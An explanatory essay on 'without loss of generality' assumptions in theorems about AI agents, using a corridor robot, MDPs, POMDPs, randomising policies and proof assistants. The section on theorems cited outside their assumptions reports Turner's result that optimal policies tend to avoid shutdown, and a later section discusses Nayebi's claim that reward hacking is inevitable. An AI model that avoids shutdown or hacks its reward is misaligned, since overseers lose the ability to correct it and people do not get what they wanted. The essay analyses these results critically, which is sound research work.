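# "Without loss of generality" in proofs about AI agents: when a simplifying assumption is harmless and when it changes the result

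## What "without loss of generality" means, and how proofs describe agents

"Without loss of generality" (WLOG) is a phrase that mathematicians attach to an assumption when they can turn a proof of the narrower case into a proof of every case. It is common throughout mathematics, and it matters in the theory of agents, the part of AI research that deals with theorems about systems that observe an environment and choose actions in it. Researchers in that field usually narrow the case first, by assuming that the agent never randomises, that it sees the whole state of its world, that its rewards stay between fixed limits, or that the true environment is among the hypotheses it started with. Some of these assumptions are harmless, but others limit the theorem to systems unlike any that people will build, and readers often can't tell from the wording which kind they are looking at.

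The textbook case is a claim that treats two numbers alike, such as the formula max(x, y) = (x + y + |x − y|)/2 for real numbers x and y. A proof can assume, without loss of generality, that x ≤ y. Then the left side is y. Since |x − y| = y − x, the right side is (x + y + y − x)/2, which is also y. The remaining case is x > y, say x = 7 and y = 3. The formula stays the same when x and y are swapped, because max(x, y) = max(y, x), x + y = y + x and |x − y| = |y − x|. So we can call the 3 "x" and the 7 "y", apply the case already proved, and change the names back.

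Swapping the names is a simple reduction, a rule that turns each general case into a special case and carries the conclusion back. Saying "without loss of generality" when no reduction exists is a mistake. For example, the claim that x − y is never positive has a correct one-line proof when x ≤ y, but it is false for real numbers in general. Swapping x and y changes the claim, so proving it for x ≤ y does not prove it for x > y.

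Harrison, in *Without Loss of Generality*, had to spell the step out for a computer. In HOL Light, the proof-checking program he used, the principle is itself a theorem with two premises: that a property holds of (x, y) exactly when it holds of (y, x), and that it holds whenever x ≤ y. He then extended it to three numbers to prove Schur's inequality, which states that for non-negative a, b, c and a whole number k ≥ 0,

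aᵏ(a − b)(a − c) + bᵏ(b − a)(b − c) + cᵏ(c − a)(c − b) ≥ 0.

Three numbers can be ordered in six ways. We assume a ≤ b ≤ c and regroup the sum as (c − b)[cᵏ(c − a) − bᵏ(b − a)] + aᵏ(c − a)(b − a). Since c is at least as large as b, the square bracket cannot be negative, and neither can any other factor. The proof relies on this ordering, but the result holds for all six because the inequality treats a, b and c identically. Checking that a problem has the symmetry it seems to have can be the laborious part. Harrison quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales, who needed nearly a hundred lemmas to show that his symmetries preserved all the relevant structure.

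### A reduction, a convenience and an idealisation

In papers about agents, a harmless assumption can appear right next to one that changes the result considerably. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) takes three quite different steps within a few paragraphs. One is to define an agent as a policy, a rule that takes in a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. This definition includes agents without memory, whose policies depend only on the current state (Markov policies), because a rule can ignore most of its input. Richens and colleagues note that "any policy (e.g. a Markov policy) can be represented in this way". This is a true WLOG step, although they do not use the phrase.

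Their next sentence begins "For simplicity, we assume that the environment is fully observed by the agent" and goes on to add that the agent never randomises. They don't show that the general case, where the agent may see only part of the environment and may randomise, reduces to this one. These are therefore simplifying assumptions, and the general version needs its own proof because it might be true, false, or true with weaker bounds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions and shows that the theorem still holds, though the reconstruction of the environment is less accurate when the agent randomises.

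An idealisation is different again, because nobody assumes that real agents match it or reduce to it. Richens and colleagues, for example, define an optimal agent as one that maximises its probability of success on every goal in a given set. They then write, "Real agents are rarely optimal", and state their main theorem for a weaker agent, whose probability of success on each goal need only be at least a fixed fraction of the optimal agent's.

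The words "for simplicity" do not always mean that a result has become less general, though. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of certain theorems about agents and power, Thorstad (2026) presents one of the theorems only for policies that do not randomise. He notes that the original theorem also covers policies that do, so the simplification restricts only his presentation.

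### A robot in a corridor

Stating such assumptions exactly requires a few definitions, all of which can be illustrated with a robot in a corridor. The corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger in cell 5 (Cifuentes uses a similar five-state line). The agent is the robot, which starts in cell 3. The environment is everything the robot's decision rule acts on, including the robot's own motors. At each step the robot takes an action, left or right. Because the motors sometimes slip, the robot moves one cell in that direction with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1. If it tries to move into an end wall, it stays where it is.

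The cell number is the state. If the robot receives that number at every step, it faces a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of how the robot got there. Formally, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, usually together with rewards and a discount factor. The corridor is also a communicating environment, meaning that the robot can get from any cell to any other, so no mistake is permanent. An inescapable pit in cell 1 would make the environment non-communicating, because the robot could not get from there to any other cell.

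Suppose the robot no longer sees its cell number and instead has a touch sensor with two readings, "wall" in cells 1 and 5 and "open" in the three cells between. Each reading is an observation. The corridor is the same, but the robot now faces a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which it sees the state only through incomplete or noisy observations. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey, notes that the effects of an action can depend on any aspect of the state, while the choice of action can depend only on what the agent observes and remembers. Memory therefore becomes useful. If the robot reads "wall", pushes right and then reads "open", it must be in cell 2, because in cell 5 the push would have left it against the wall. The reading "open" by itself fits three cells. Full visibility is one special case of the POMDP, and a sensor that returns the same reading everywhere is another.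 A theorem about all POMDPs therefore covers MDPs, but extending a theorem about MDPs to all POMDPs requires a further argument.

The sequence "wall, right, open" is a history, the record of observations and actions up to now. (Cifuentes reserves "history" for an infinite sequence and calls the record so far a finite history.) A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action based on the history. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history, such as "always right". A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action given the history, such as 0.7 for right and 0.3 for left. Deterministic policies are the special case in which a single action gets probability 1.

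A reward is a number that scores a step. Let the robot earn 1 for every step that it begins at the charger and 0 for every other step. Over an endless run such a total can grow without limit, so theorists discount: they multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected discounted total,

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

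If the robot can see its cell number again and γ is 0.9, the best policy is to push right forever. The value of this policy from cell 5 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Because a push works nine times in ten, the value from cell 4 satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × V), so V is about 8.90. The same calculation gives about 7.92 for cell 3. Thorstad describes an equivalent method, which multiplies a policy's discounted visits to each state by that state's reward and adds the results. Only cell 5 gives a reward, and that reward is 1, so 7.92 is also the expected discounted number of steps that the robot spends at the charger when it starts in cell 3.

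Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy. A robot that first pushes left and then always pushes right has a value of about 6.4 from cell 3, so its regret is about 1.5. Papers measure this shortfall in different units. Richens and colleagues give their agents goals instead of rewards and measure the shortfall as a proportion. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds at each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. If the best policy would reach some goal 90% of the time and the robot reaches it 72% of the time, the robot meets the bound for that goal with δ = 0.2.

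### Guarantees, impossibility results and necessity theorems

A guarantee is a theorem that something good holds for every case in a class. Cifuentes restates one that Richens and colleagues use as an intermediate step: in any finite communicating environment with a visible state, for any chosen state, some policy reaches it with probability 1. For cell 5 of the corridor, the policy is to keep pushing right. One push fails with probability 0.1, ten in a row fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, and the chance of slipping for ever is zero. A robot in the pit would have no such policy, so the theorem has to assume that the environment is communicating.

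An impossibility result is a theorem that no agent or method succeeds on every case in a class. Richens and colleagues prove one about myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next step. They show that no procedure lets an observer narrow down the environment's transition probabilities at all, even given the complete policy of an optimal myopic agent. Suppose the robot in the corridor is in cell 3 and its goal is to be in cell 4 one step from now. Its best action is "right" whether the motors work 90% of the time or 20%, so an observer can't learn from that choice how often they slip.

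A necessity theorem shows that every agent that performs well enough must have a certain property. The main result of the same paper is a necessity theorem. It shows that if an agent keeps its failure rate bounded over goals that consist of many sub-goals in sequence, then its policy alone determines an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. The theorem does not show how to build such an agent or prove that one exists for any particular environment.

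Each kind of theorem has a different kind of counterexample. The guarantee would be false if the promised policy didn't exist in even one environment in the class. The impossibility result would be false if a single method worked throughout its class, and the necessity theorem if a single competent agent lacked the property.

### Theorems cited for systems outside their assumptions

These assumptions matter outside mathematics because people cite the theorems for more than finite corridors. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models that predict what a software environment will return to an AI agent: the output of a terminal command, the results of a search, the next screen of a phone. Its introduction credits Richens and colleagues with establishing world models "not merely as useful but as necessary for general-purpose agents". Their theorem covers finite environments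 that the agent sees in full and in which no mistake is permanent. An agent at a terminal sees the text on the screen, a small part of the machine's state, and the Qwen Team lists irreversible operations among the reasons that some real environments are infeasible to run. Richens and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap in their limitations, where they write that it is not clear what an agent that sees only part of its environment would have to learn about the variables it cannot see.

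That citation is more defensible than it looks, because Cifuentes had extended the theorem to partial observability and randomising agents four months earlier, though still only for finite, communicating environments. A second citation in the same introduction is harder to defend. The Qwen Team cites the theorem to support the idea that an agent able to predict feedback before it acts can in principle do no worse than one that cannot. This may well be true, since an agent can always ignore a prediction, but the theorem shows that a competent agent has a model, not that having a model makes an agent competent. Neither citation affects the team's case that world models help agents, which rests on benchmark results.

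Other theorems have entered arguments about catastrophic risk. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in fully observable MDPs, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Thorstad points out that they conjectured, without extended argument, the further step to agents that accumulate resources at others' expense. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be close to optimal, so they studied a wider range of decision-makers. In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner classed both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and worried that people were taking policy proposals to Washington based on unsound reasoning about AI. He did not retract the proofs, but he complained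 that he had spent thousands of hours on them under the influence of a mistaken idea, that reinforcement learning (training by reward) produces systems that try to maximise reward.

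## What makes a reduction to a special case harmless

A reduction has four parts: a general class of cases M, a special class M₀ inside it, a map from each case in M to a case in M₀, and a way to carry the conclusion back. For the corridor robot, let M contain the five-cell corridors with a charger at one end, and let M₀ contain only the one with the charger on the right. If the charger is on the left, the map mirrors the corridor, so cell k becomes cell 6 − k and "left" and "right" change places. In M₀ the best policy is to push right forever, which has a value of about 7.92 from cell 3. Swapping the actions back shows that the best policy with the charger on the left is to push left forever, which has the same value from cell 3.

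In symbols, let P(m) be the theorem's claim about a case m. A proof of P for every case in M₀ gives P for every case in M if

for every m in M, map(m) is in M₀, and P(map(m)) implies P(m).

Harrison states nearly the same condition as a theorem of logic. His M₀ is the set of "nice" cases. He requires that some transformation takes each case to a nice one, and that the property holds after the transformation exactly when it held before. He also gives a looser version, in which the property proved for the nice case is only related to the original property. He needs it when the special case is a different kind of object, for example when a problem about a plane in three-dimensional space becomes a problem in two dimensions. Theorems about agents usually need the looser version too, since a policy for the mirrored corridor works in the original only after someone swaps its actions.

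Five tests follow from this structure:

1. Map: is there an explicit rule that turns every general case into a special one, or only a hope that one exists?
2. Preserved conclusion: does the map preserve what the theorem is about, such as the best achievable value, regret, the set of optimal policies, memory or computing time?
3. Direction: is the theorem of a kind that extends from the special class to the general one?
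4. Joint compatibility: if a proof makes several such assumptions, can they all hold at once?
5. Stability: if an assumption holds only approximately, does the conclusion hold approximately?

### The map and what it preserves

Proofs often assume that the agent has the same number of actions in every state. This is harmless because wherever a state has too few actions, we can add copies of one it already has, and if a policy picks a copy, we read it as the original. The assumption that a robot's floor has finitely many positions needs more justification. We can divide a real floor into small squares, but we also have to show that a good policy for the squares is good on the real floor.

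Whether adding copies of actions is harmless also depends on what the theorem concludes. In the five-cell corridor, always pushing right is the only optimal deterministic policy based on the current cell. If we give every cell a second, identical "right" action, there are 2⁵ = 32 optimal policies of this kind. The best value and the regret of every old policy stay the same, so theorems about value or regret proved with the copies also hold without them, but a theorem about the number of optimal policies does not.

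A reduction can easily leave out memory and computing time in the same way. We can replace a robot's program with a table that lists an action for every history without changing the robot's behavior. But with two possible sensor readings and two actions, the table could need over a trillion entries for histories of twenty steps. The replacement is therefore harmless in a theorem about what the robot achieves, but not in one about how much it must store.

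Harrison had to sort geometrical facts by the maps that preserve them. Every linear map preserves convex hulls (the convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them). Linear maps that preserve lengths also preserve angles, but other linear maps can distort them. Preserving the cross product, which turns two vectors into a third at right angles to both, requires a rotation, because a reflection can flip its sign. So whether an assumption is harmless depends on what the theorem concludes.

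### Guarantees and impossibility results extend differently

A guarantee proved for M₀ does not extend to M without a reduction. "Always push right" reaches the charger whenever it is in cell 5, and by mirror symmetry "always push left" reaches a charger in cell 1. The mirror image of a charger in cell 2 is in cell 4, so the guarantee does not cover stopping at either of those cells.

An impossibility result proved for a special case extends to any larger class without a reduction, because the larger class still contains the cases that prove it. For example, no fixed direction leads a robot to its charger both in a corridor with the charger on the left and in one with the charger on the right, so no fixed direction works in every building. But this result is about the worst case, and a robot whose building has the charger on the right can still reach it by going right.

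This asymmetry reverses if we enlarge the class of agents instead of the class of environments. Suppose the robot has only its touch sensor, starts in cell 3 and must visit both ends of the corridor. If it has no memory and never randomises, it can't. If it pushes right whenever the sensor reads "open", it never gets to the left of cell 3, and if it pushes left, it never gets to the right. A robot with memory can push right until it touches a wall and then push left, so the impossibility result does not extend to it. Any guarantee for robots without memory would extend, since a robot with memory can ignore its memory.

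We can restate the same fact as a necessity theorem: every robot that visits both ends without randomising must have memory. The theorem does not apply to robots that randomise. A memoryless robot that flips a coin at every step will visit both ends with probability 1.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Direction matters a good deal for some results on how hard it is to align AI systems with people. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how much a group of people and AI systems must communicate before they agree on what is wanted. Nayebi (2026) revised and extended the analysis in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*.

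There are N agents and M tasks. Each task has at most D possible states and a function that scores every state between 0 and 1. Each agent starts with a prior (its initial probabilities for the states) and some private information. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs. They have agreed on a task when, with probability above 1 − δ, their expected scores differ by at most ε.

Nayebi's most general lower bound is that, for some tasks and priors, any method of communicating needs at least on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits. In the 2025 proof, each agent privately holds a whole number drawn uniformly from a range of size 2ⁿ, and the score is the sum of all the numbers divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. An agent can't estimate the sum closely without some information about the other numbers. For two agents, the proof gives a minimum of log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits per task.

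The agents in this proof have unlimited computing power, reason perfectly and share a common prior. These assumptions are harmless in an impossibility result, though they would severely restrict a guarantee. Any method available to agents with less computing power is also available to these agents, and a class of problems that allows different priors still includes the problems in which the priors are the same. Nayebi makes the first point, arguing that if agreement is hard for ideal agents, it can only be harder for real ones.

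Although the proof assumes ideal agents, it also uses worst-case tasks. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the formula for two agents gives about 5.5 bits per task, so a million such tasks would take about 5.5 million bits, less than a megabyte. The bound becomes impractically large only when the number of separate objectives is astronomical. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of the work, gives the example of a distinct objective for every state of the world. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. That would follow if human values were like the numbers in the proof, where settling one tells the agents nothing about the next. The theorem does not show that they are, and someone who knows a stranger's view of theft can usually guess their view of fraud.

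The factor N² is also doubtful. The 2025 proof gets it by adding up the minimum number of bits for every pair of agents, which is valid only if no bit counts toward two pairs. In the proof's own example, the agents could pass a running total along a chain, rounding at each step, and then send the final sum back to everyone. This takes on the order of N log(N/ε) bits per task, far fewer than N² log(1/ε) for a large group. Some other example might still need N². The factor M does not depend on this step.

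Nayebi (2026) also claims that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Reward hacking means scoring well on the given measure without doing what people wanted. The supporting result is again about the worst case, this time for agents that estimate each other's beliefs from random samples. For any such method, there are two agents whose priors differ by a tiny amount ν and who need on the order of 1/ν samples. If ν shrinks exponentially as D grows, the number of samples grows exponentially. The result doesn't establish that any particular system will hack its reward, but it is a good reason not to rely on random sampling to find rare dangers. Nayebi accordingly recommends concentrating oversight on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety.

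Nayebi's guarantees are a different matter, because here the idealisations do limit the result. He proves that perfectly rational agents reach agreement after at most on the order of

M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The proof requires that the agents know how one another's information is divided up, that they update correctly on every message and that they want to cooperate. Nayebi concedes that people are not rational in this sense. He replies that the human has a reason to cooperate, since the AI system is trying to agree with the human's own preferences. That answers a worry about motives, but it doesn't make anybody update their beliefs correctly. He assumes that the number of states is finite on the ground that a physical agent can only ever encounter finitely many. This is reasonable, but D can still be enormous. A task whose state consists of 40 yes-or-no facts has 2⁴⁰ states, about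 1.1 trillion.

For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, the upper bound is exponential in D. Nayebi works out one case in which two agents share a prior, have a single task and need only agree within ε = 1/2, but must also be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners. The formula gives more steps than there are atoms in the universe. That many steps would be enough, but the bound doesn't show that any agents would need them.

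The 2025 version lists conditions under which agreement is more feasible. The most important is having fewer tasks with fewer states. It also helps if the agents' updated beliefs are easy to sample from. If a state consists of many independent yes-or-no facts, an agent that learns some of them can fix those and draw the rest one at a time. A common prior helps but is not enough. The agents also need some ability to model one another, remember messages and reason fairly well. Any noise in the messages must have a smooth enough distribution, such as a bell curve but not a uniform distribution. Anyone who relies on the resulting guarantee has to check these conditions against the actual system.

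Nayebi applies a similar standard to earlier models. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and he objects that the guarantee holds only if the judge is correct and unbiased. A later version also requires the AI systems to compute efficiently, which he says excludes problems whose solution has no transcript short enough for a person to check. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot and a human work for the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. Nayebi notes that the two implicitly share the same prior in this model, which he thinks is unrealistic even for two people.

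These are fair objections to guarantees, but they don't apply to lower bounds. His own lower bound illustrates this, since its hard example has a common prior. His complaint that CIRL condenses past interaction into a belief state (the robot's current probabilities for whatever it can't see) is weaker. If the robot's model is correct, the belief state contains everything in the record that bears on future reward, so condensing the record doesn't change the best achievable value.

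Some of Nayebi's own WLOG steps are also valid for only one kind of bound. He assumes that all the people take equally long to answer a question, which the 2025 version justifies by replacing each person's time with that of the slowest. This is valid for an upper bound on the total, but a lower bound would need the fastest person's time. He makes this distinction for D, which stands for the largest task in his upper bounds and the smallest in his lower bounds. Rescaling scores to lie between 0 and 1 needs similar care because it also changes ε. If people score outcomes from 0 to 100 and want to agree within one point, ε becomes 0.01 after rescaling, and 1/ε² goes from 1 to 10,000.

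### Assumptions that exclude each other

If a claim treats two different numbers x and y alike, we can assume either that x < y or that y < x, but not both. Assuming both would be an obvious mistake here, but a similar one is easier to miss in the corridor. Suppose one of the robot's motors is stronger than the other. By taking the mirror image if necessary, we can assume either that the charger is on the right or that the stronger motor pushes right. We can't assume both, because if the charger is on the right and the stronger motor pushes left, taking the mirror image makes the stronger motor push right but also moves the charger to the left.

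When a proof makes one reduction after another, the second map must not undo the first. Harrison's longest example involves two points in a plane in three-dimensional space. He assumes in turn that the plane is horizontal, that the third dimension can be dropped, that the first point is at the origin, and that the second lies on an axis. The last step is a rotation about the origin, which leaves the first point where it was. If he had put the second point on the axis before moving the first to the origin, that move would generally have taken the second point off the axis.

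A more serious conflict arises in theorems about agents when the proof treats the whole history as the state. The agent then sees the full state, but histories only get longer, so it can never return to an earlier state and the environment can't be communicating.

### Assumptions that hold only approximately

A true reduction covers every case in M, but real systems often satisfy M's own assumptions only roughly. Suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance of breaking down for good at each step. The corridor is then almost communicating. In the original corridor, the robot that always pushes right returns to the charger or stays there forever with probability 1. With breakdowns, it has about an even chance of lasting 693 steps, and the probability that it runs forever is zero. Its discounted value from cell 5 falls only from 10 to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.999), or about 9.91. So even a small chance of breakdown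 removes the guarantee about an endless run, while the result about discounted value still holds approximately.

Nayebi's work contains a less obvious case. The 2025 version suggests that AI systems trained largely on human data may have priors close to people's, even if the priors are not identical. Nayebi (2026) gives a lower bound for methods in which the agents first construct a common prior and no single bit changes their beliefs too sharply. In the worst case these methods need on the order of

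M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)]

bits, where ν measures the distance between the agents' priors. If the priors are identical, the term Dν disappears. If ν is 0.001 and the task has 2⁴⁰ states, Dν is about a billion. For these methods, then, almost sharing a prior can be much more expensive than sharing one. Learning agents can run into similar trouble when all their hypotheses are slightly wrong, because small errors can compound.

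### What a proof assistant checks

Proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs, require a proof for any step made "without loss of generality". Harrison considered two ways to interpret the phrase. The first treats it as shorthand for several nearly identical proofs, which the user could write by copying one and changing the names. He thought this clumsy, wasteful and unfaithful to what mathematicians mean. He preferred the second, which treats the phrase as an appeal to a general principle proved once, like the theorem about two numbers in HOL Light.

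Lean, another proof assistant, has a command called wlog. According to the documentation of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, the user proves the theorem with the extra assumption, and then proves that the case without it reduces to the case with it. In the corridor example, the extra assumption would be that the charger is on the right. For the second part, the user has a corridor with the charger somewhere else, together with the result for every corridor that has it on the right, and has to supply the mirror reflection that connects them.

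An older version of the `wlog` command, described in mathlib's *tactic.wlog*, worked only by reordering variables. Users had to show that the orderings covered every case, that the theorem held for one of them, and that reordering made no difference. In *wlog*, a discussion among the library's developers, Commelin (2022) proposed a simpler design. He warned that each use would grow from one line to three or four, but said the extra proofs would still be very easy.

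The leftover case need not be symmetrical to the main one. *Wlog* (Unruh, 2024) introduced a similar command for the proof assistant Isabelle. Its example is a proof that the equation zⁿ = c has exactly n complex solutions when c is not 0, which assumes that n is positive. If n is 0, the left side is always 1, so either every z is a solution or none is. Isabelle defines the size of an infinite set as 0, so the number of solutions is 0 either way and the theorem holds. This trivial case is proved separately rather than mapped to the main one, and Harrison notes that mathematicians sometimes use "without loss of generality" in this sense too.

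These commands catch a missing map, a conclusion that the map doesn't preserve and two assumptions that can't both be true, because each leaves the user with something they can't prove. They apply only to assumptions that the user makes during a proof. If the theorem begins "in every finite communicating environment", the user doesn't have to justify that restriction. The commands don't check definitions either, so a machine-checked model of an environment can still describe the real one poorly. Lean could check a proof about Nayebi's perfectly rational agents without anyone having to show that such agents exist.

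## Assuming that the agent does not randomise

Proofs about agents often consider only deterministic policies. For a theorem about the best achievable value in a finite MDP with discounted rewards, this doesn't change the result, because some deterministic policy does at least as well as every stochastic one. The same holds in a POMDP if the agent remembers its whole history. But an agent can sometimes do better by randomising if it has limited memory, has to keep to a budget, or faces someone who knows its policy.

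### Why a coin flip can't beat the best action

Let V*(s) be the best value that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a first and then acting as well as possible. If r(s, a) is the expected reward for the first step, then

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An agent that randomises in state s gets at most the average of these values, weighted by its probability of choosing each action. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the agent would do at least as well by always taking the action with the highest Q*. In the corridor with the charger in cell 5 and γ = 0.9, pushing right from cell 4 is worth about 8.90, while pushing left once and then returning to the best policy is worth about 7.22. A robot that flips a coin for that one push gets about 8.06.

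To extend this from a single step to the whole run, we pick an action with the highest Q* in each state. A robot that takes these actions for n steps and then acts as well as possible still achieves V*. If it instead keeps taking them forever, only the rewards after the first n steps can change, and discounting multiplies those by γⁿ or less. Since n can be as large as we like, this deterministic policy achieves V* too.

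The proof requires that a best action exists. If there were infinitely many actions and action k gave a reward of 1 − 1/k, action k + 1 would always give a higher reward, so no policy would be optimal, whether or not it randomised.

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, prove the same result without discounting, for the average reward per step. They describe a policy by the long-run share of time the agent spends on each combination of state and action. In an MDP the possible shares form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. The average reward is a linear function of the shares, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Their proof assumes that each policy settles into the same long-run pattern wherever the agent starts.

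### An agent that remembers everything

In a POMDP we can treat the whole history as the state and repeat the argument, since for each history some action is at least as good as any average over actions. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, sketch a different proof that makes the role of memory easier to see. Suppose that the robot rolls its dice before the run begins, once for every history it might encounter, writes the resulting actions in a table, and then follows the table deterministically. Its expected reward before rolling is the average over all the tables it might write, so at least one table does at least as well as the average, and a robot that always uses that table does not need to randomise.

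Rolling in advance makes no difference because a history gets longer at every step. The robot can't meet the same history twice in one run, so it uses each entry at most once. In game theory, a single table is a pure strategy, a random choice among tables is a mixed strategy, and rolling afresh at each decision is a behavioural strategy. Kuhn's theorem shows that mixed and behavioural strategies can achieve the same results if the agent has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets anything it has observed or done. A single agent with perfect recall may be indifferent about randomising, but it never has a strict reason to do so, as *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes.

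### Acting twice on the same information

The proof fails when an agent can face the same entry of its table twice. The standard example is Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver. In the version in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025), the driver comes to junction X and then, if he continues, to junction Y. The payoff is 0 for exiting at X, 4 for exiting at Y, and 1 for continuing past both. The driver can't tell the junctions apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

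The driver has only two deterministic plans. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. If he instead continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is greatest when he continues with probability p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. As *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) explains, he must use the same rule at both junctions because he doesn't know which one he is facing. If that rule randomises at each junction, he can continue at X and exit at Y. Randomising once before he sets out would not help, because he would follow the same instruction at both junctions and get either 0 or 1.

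Forgetting does not by itself give an agent a reason to randomise. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) defines a player as absent-minded if two points on the same path through the game look identical to her, so that she cannot tell even how many times she has acted. A player can be forgetful without being absent-minded. In another game from *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, a player sees a chance event come out L or R, chooses l or r, and then chooses A or B. When she makes the final choice, she remembers her first choice but not the event. Suppose she wins if she ends with A after L or B after R. She can win every time without randomising by choosing l after L and r after R, then using her first choice to work out what the event was.

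*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) states that a decision problem without absent-mindedness always has an optimal pure strategy. The reason is that a forgetful agent still uses each entry in its table at most once per run unless it is absent-minded, even if it has fewer entries than an agent with perfect recall. The paper credits Isbell (1957) with the result that absent-minded agents need randomisation.

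### Policies without memory

A memoryless policy chooses an action from the current observation alone. If an observation can recur, an agent with such a policy is absent-minded, and many real controllers are roughly like this because memory and computing power cost money. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, give a small example in which two states look "blue" to the agent but need different actions. Every deterministic memoryless policy takes the same action in both states, so none is certain to reach the target. An agent that picks each of the two actions with probability 1/2 whenever it sees blue eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

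Montúfar and colleagues describe a maze with a similar trap. The agent senses only the walls around it, so cells 3 and 9 look the same, but it must go east from one and west from the other to reach the reward. Under every deterministic memoryless policy, the agent loops forever without reaching the reward. The best memoryless policy chooses between east and west at random.

Another of their examples, in its simplest version, has two actions and two states that the agent can't tell apart. Each state has a different matching action, which earns 1 and moves the agent to a random state. The other action earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes the same action soon lands in the state where that action fails and stays there, so its long-run average is −1 per step. An agent that flips a coin at each step matches half the time and averages 0.

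The agent can do better still without randomising if it has a clock. Suppose it alternates between the two actions. Its next action always matches after a mismatch and matches half the time after a match. In the long run, two-thirds of its actions match, for an average of 1/3 per step. Sinha and Mahajan prove more generally, for discounted rewards, that an agent with any limited memory loses nothing by being deterministic if its rule can change from one time step to the next. An agent with a clock never faces the same combination of time and memory twice, but an agent without one may need to randomise. In their example, which has three states and no informative observations, the best fixed rule takes one of the two actions with probability about 0.39.

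A clock doesn't help if the same policy has to act in many places at once. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the example of a system that recommends content on many phones and is meant to learn what people like. If every phone follows the same deterministic policy, all the users see the same content and the system learns very little. It would learn more by randomising on each phone. If the policy could use a different serial number on each phone, it could vary the content without randomising.

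How much a memoryless agent needs to randomise depends on how ambiguous its observations are. According to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021), the agent never needs to randomise among more actions than there are states compatible with its observation. If the observation identifies the state, the agent doesn't need to randomise at all.

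The advantage of randomising may be smaller in practice than these examples suggest. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) reports that stochastic memoryless policies outperformed deterministic ones in several studies, but that later experiments by Cohen and Parmentier cast doubt on how general this is. It also cites a proof that deterministic policies based on a long enough stretch of recent history come as close as we like to the best achievable value. Researchers can therefore reasonably look for a deterministic policy when they want a good controller, but they can't assume that agents are deterministic when proving a theorem about all memoryless agents.

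### Keeping to a budget

Even an agent with perfect recall may need to randomise in a constrained MDP, which is an MDP with a limit on expected cost. Suppose that the agent makes a single decision. "Work" earns a reward of 1 and costs 1, "rest" earns 0 and costs 0, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.5. Working with certainty breaks the limit, so the best the agent can do without randomising is to rest and earn 0. Working with probability 0.5 meets the limit exactly and earns an expected reward of 0.5, which is the most that any permitted policy can earn.

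The table argument fails because the best table in the mixture is "work", which exceeds the cost limit. For this reason, Sinha and Mahajan restrict their proof to the unconstrained case. As with limited memory, a clock can sometimes replace randomisation. If the agent makes the decision repeatedly and the limit applies to its long-run average cost, it can work on every other step and also earn an average of 0.5 per step.

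Whether randomising is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. The agent that works with probability 0.5 satisfies the limit on average but exceeds it in half of all runs. If the cost is an injury and the limit has to hold in every run, the agent is not allowed to work at all, so the deterministic policy "rest" is optimal again.

### Opponents and predictors

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who knows this. A player who chooses each option with probability 1/3 breaks even on average, including against an opponent who knows these probabilities. With a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the best deterministic policy is worth −1 against such an opponent and the best stochastic policy is worth 0. Memory doesn't help a deterministic player, because the opponent knows how the player will use it.

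If the opponent's behavior is fixed in advance, the player faces an MDP or a POMDP. For example, always playing paper is optimal against someone who always plays rock. So a proof can assume that a player's best response to a fixed strategy is deterministic, but not that the best policy is deterministic when others will respond to it.

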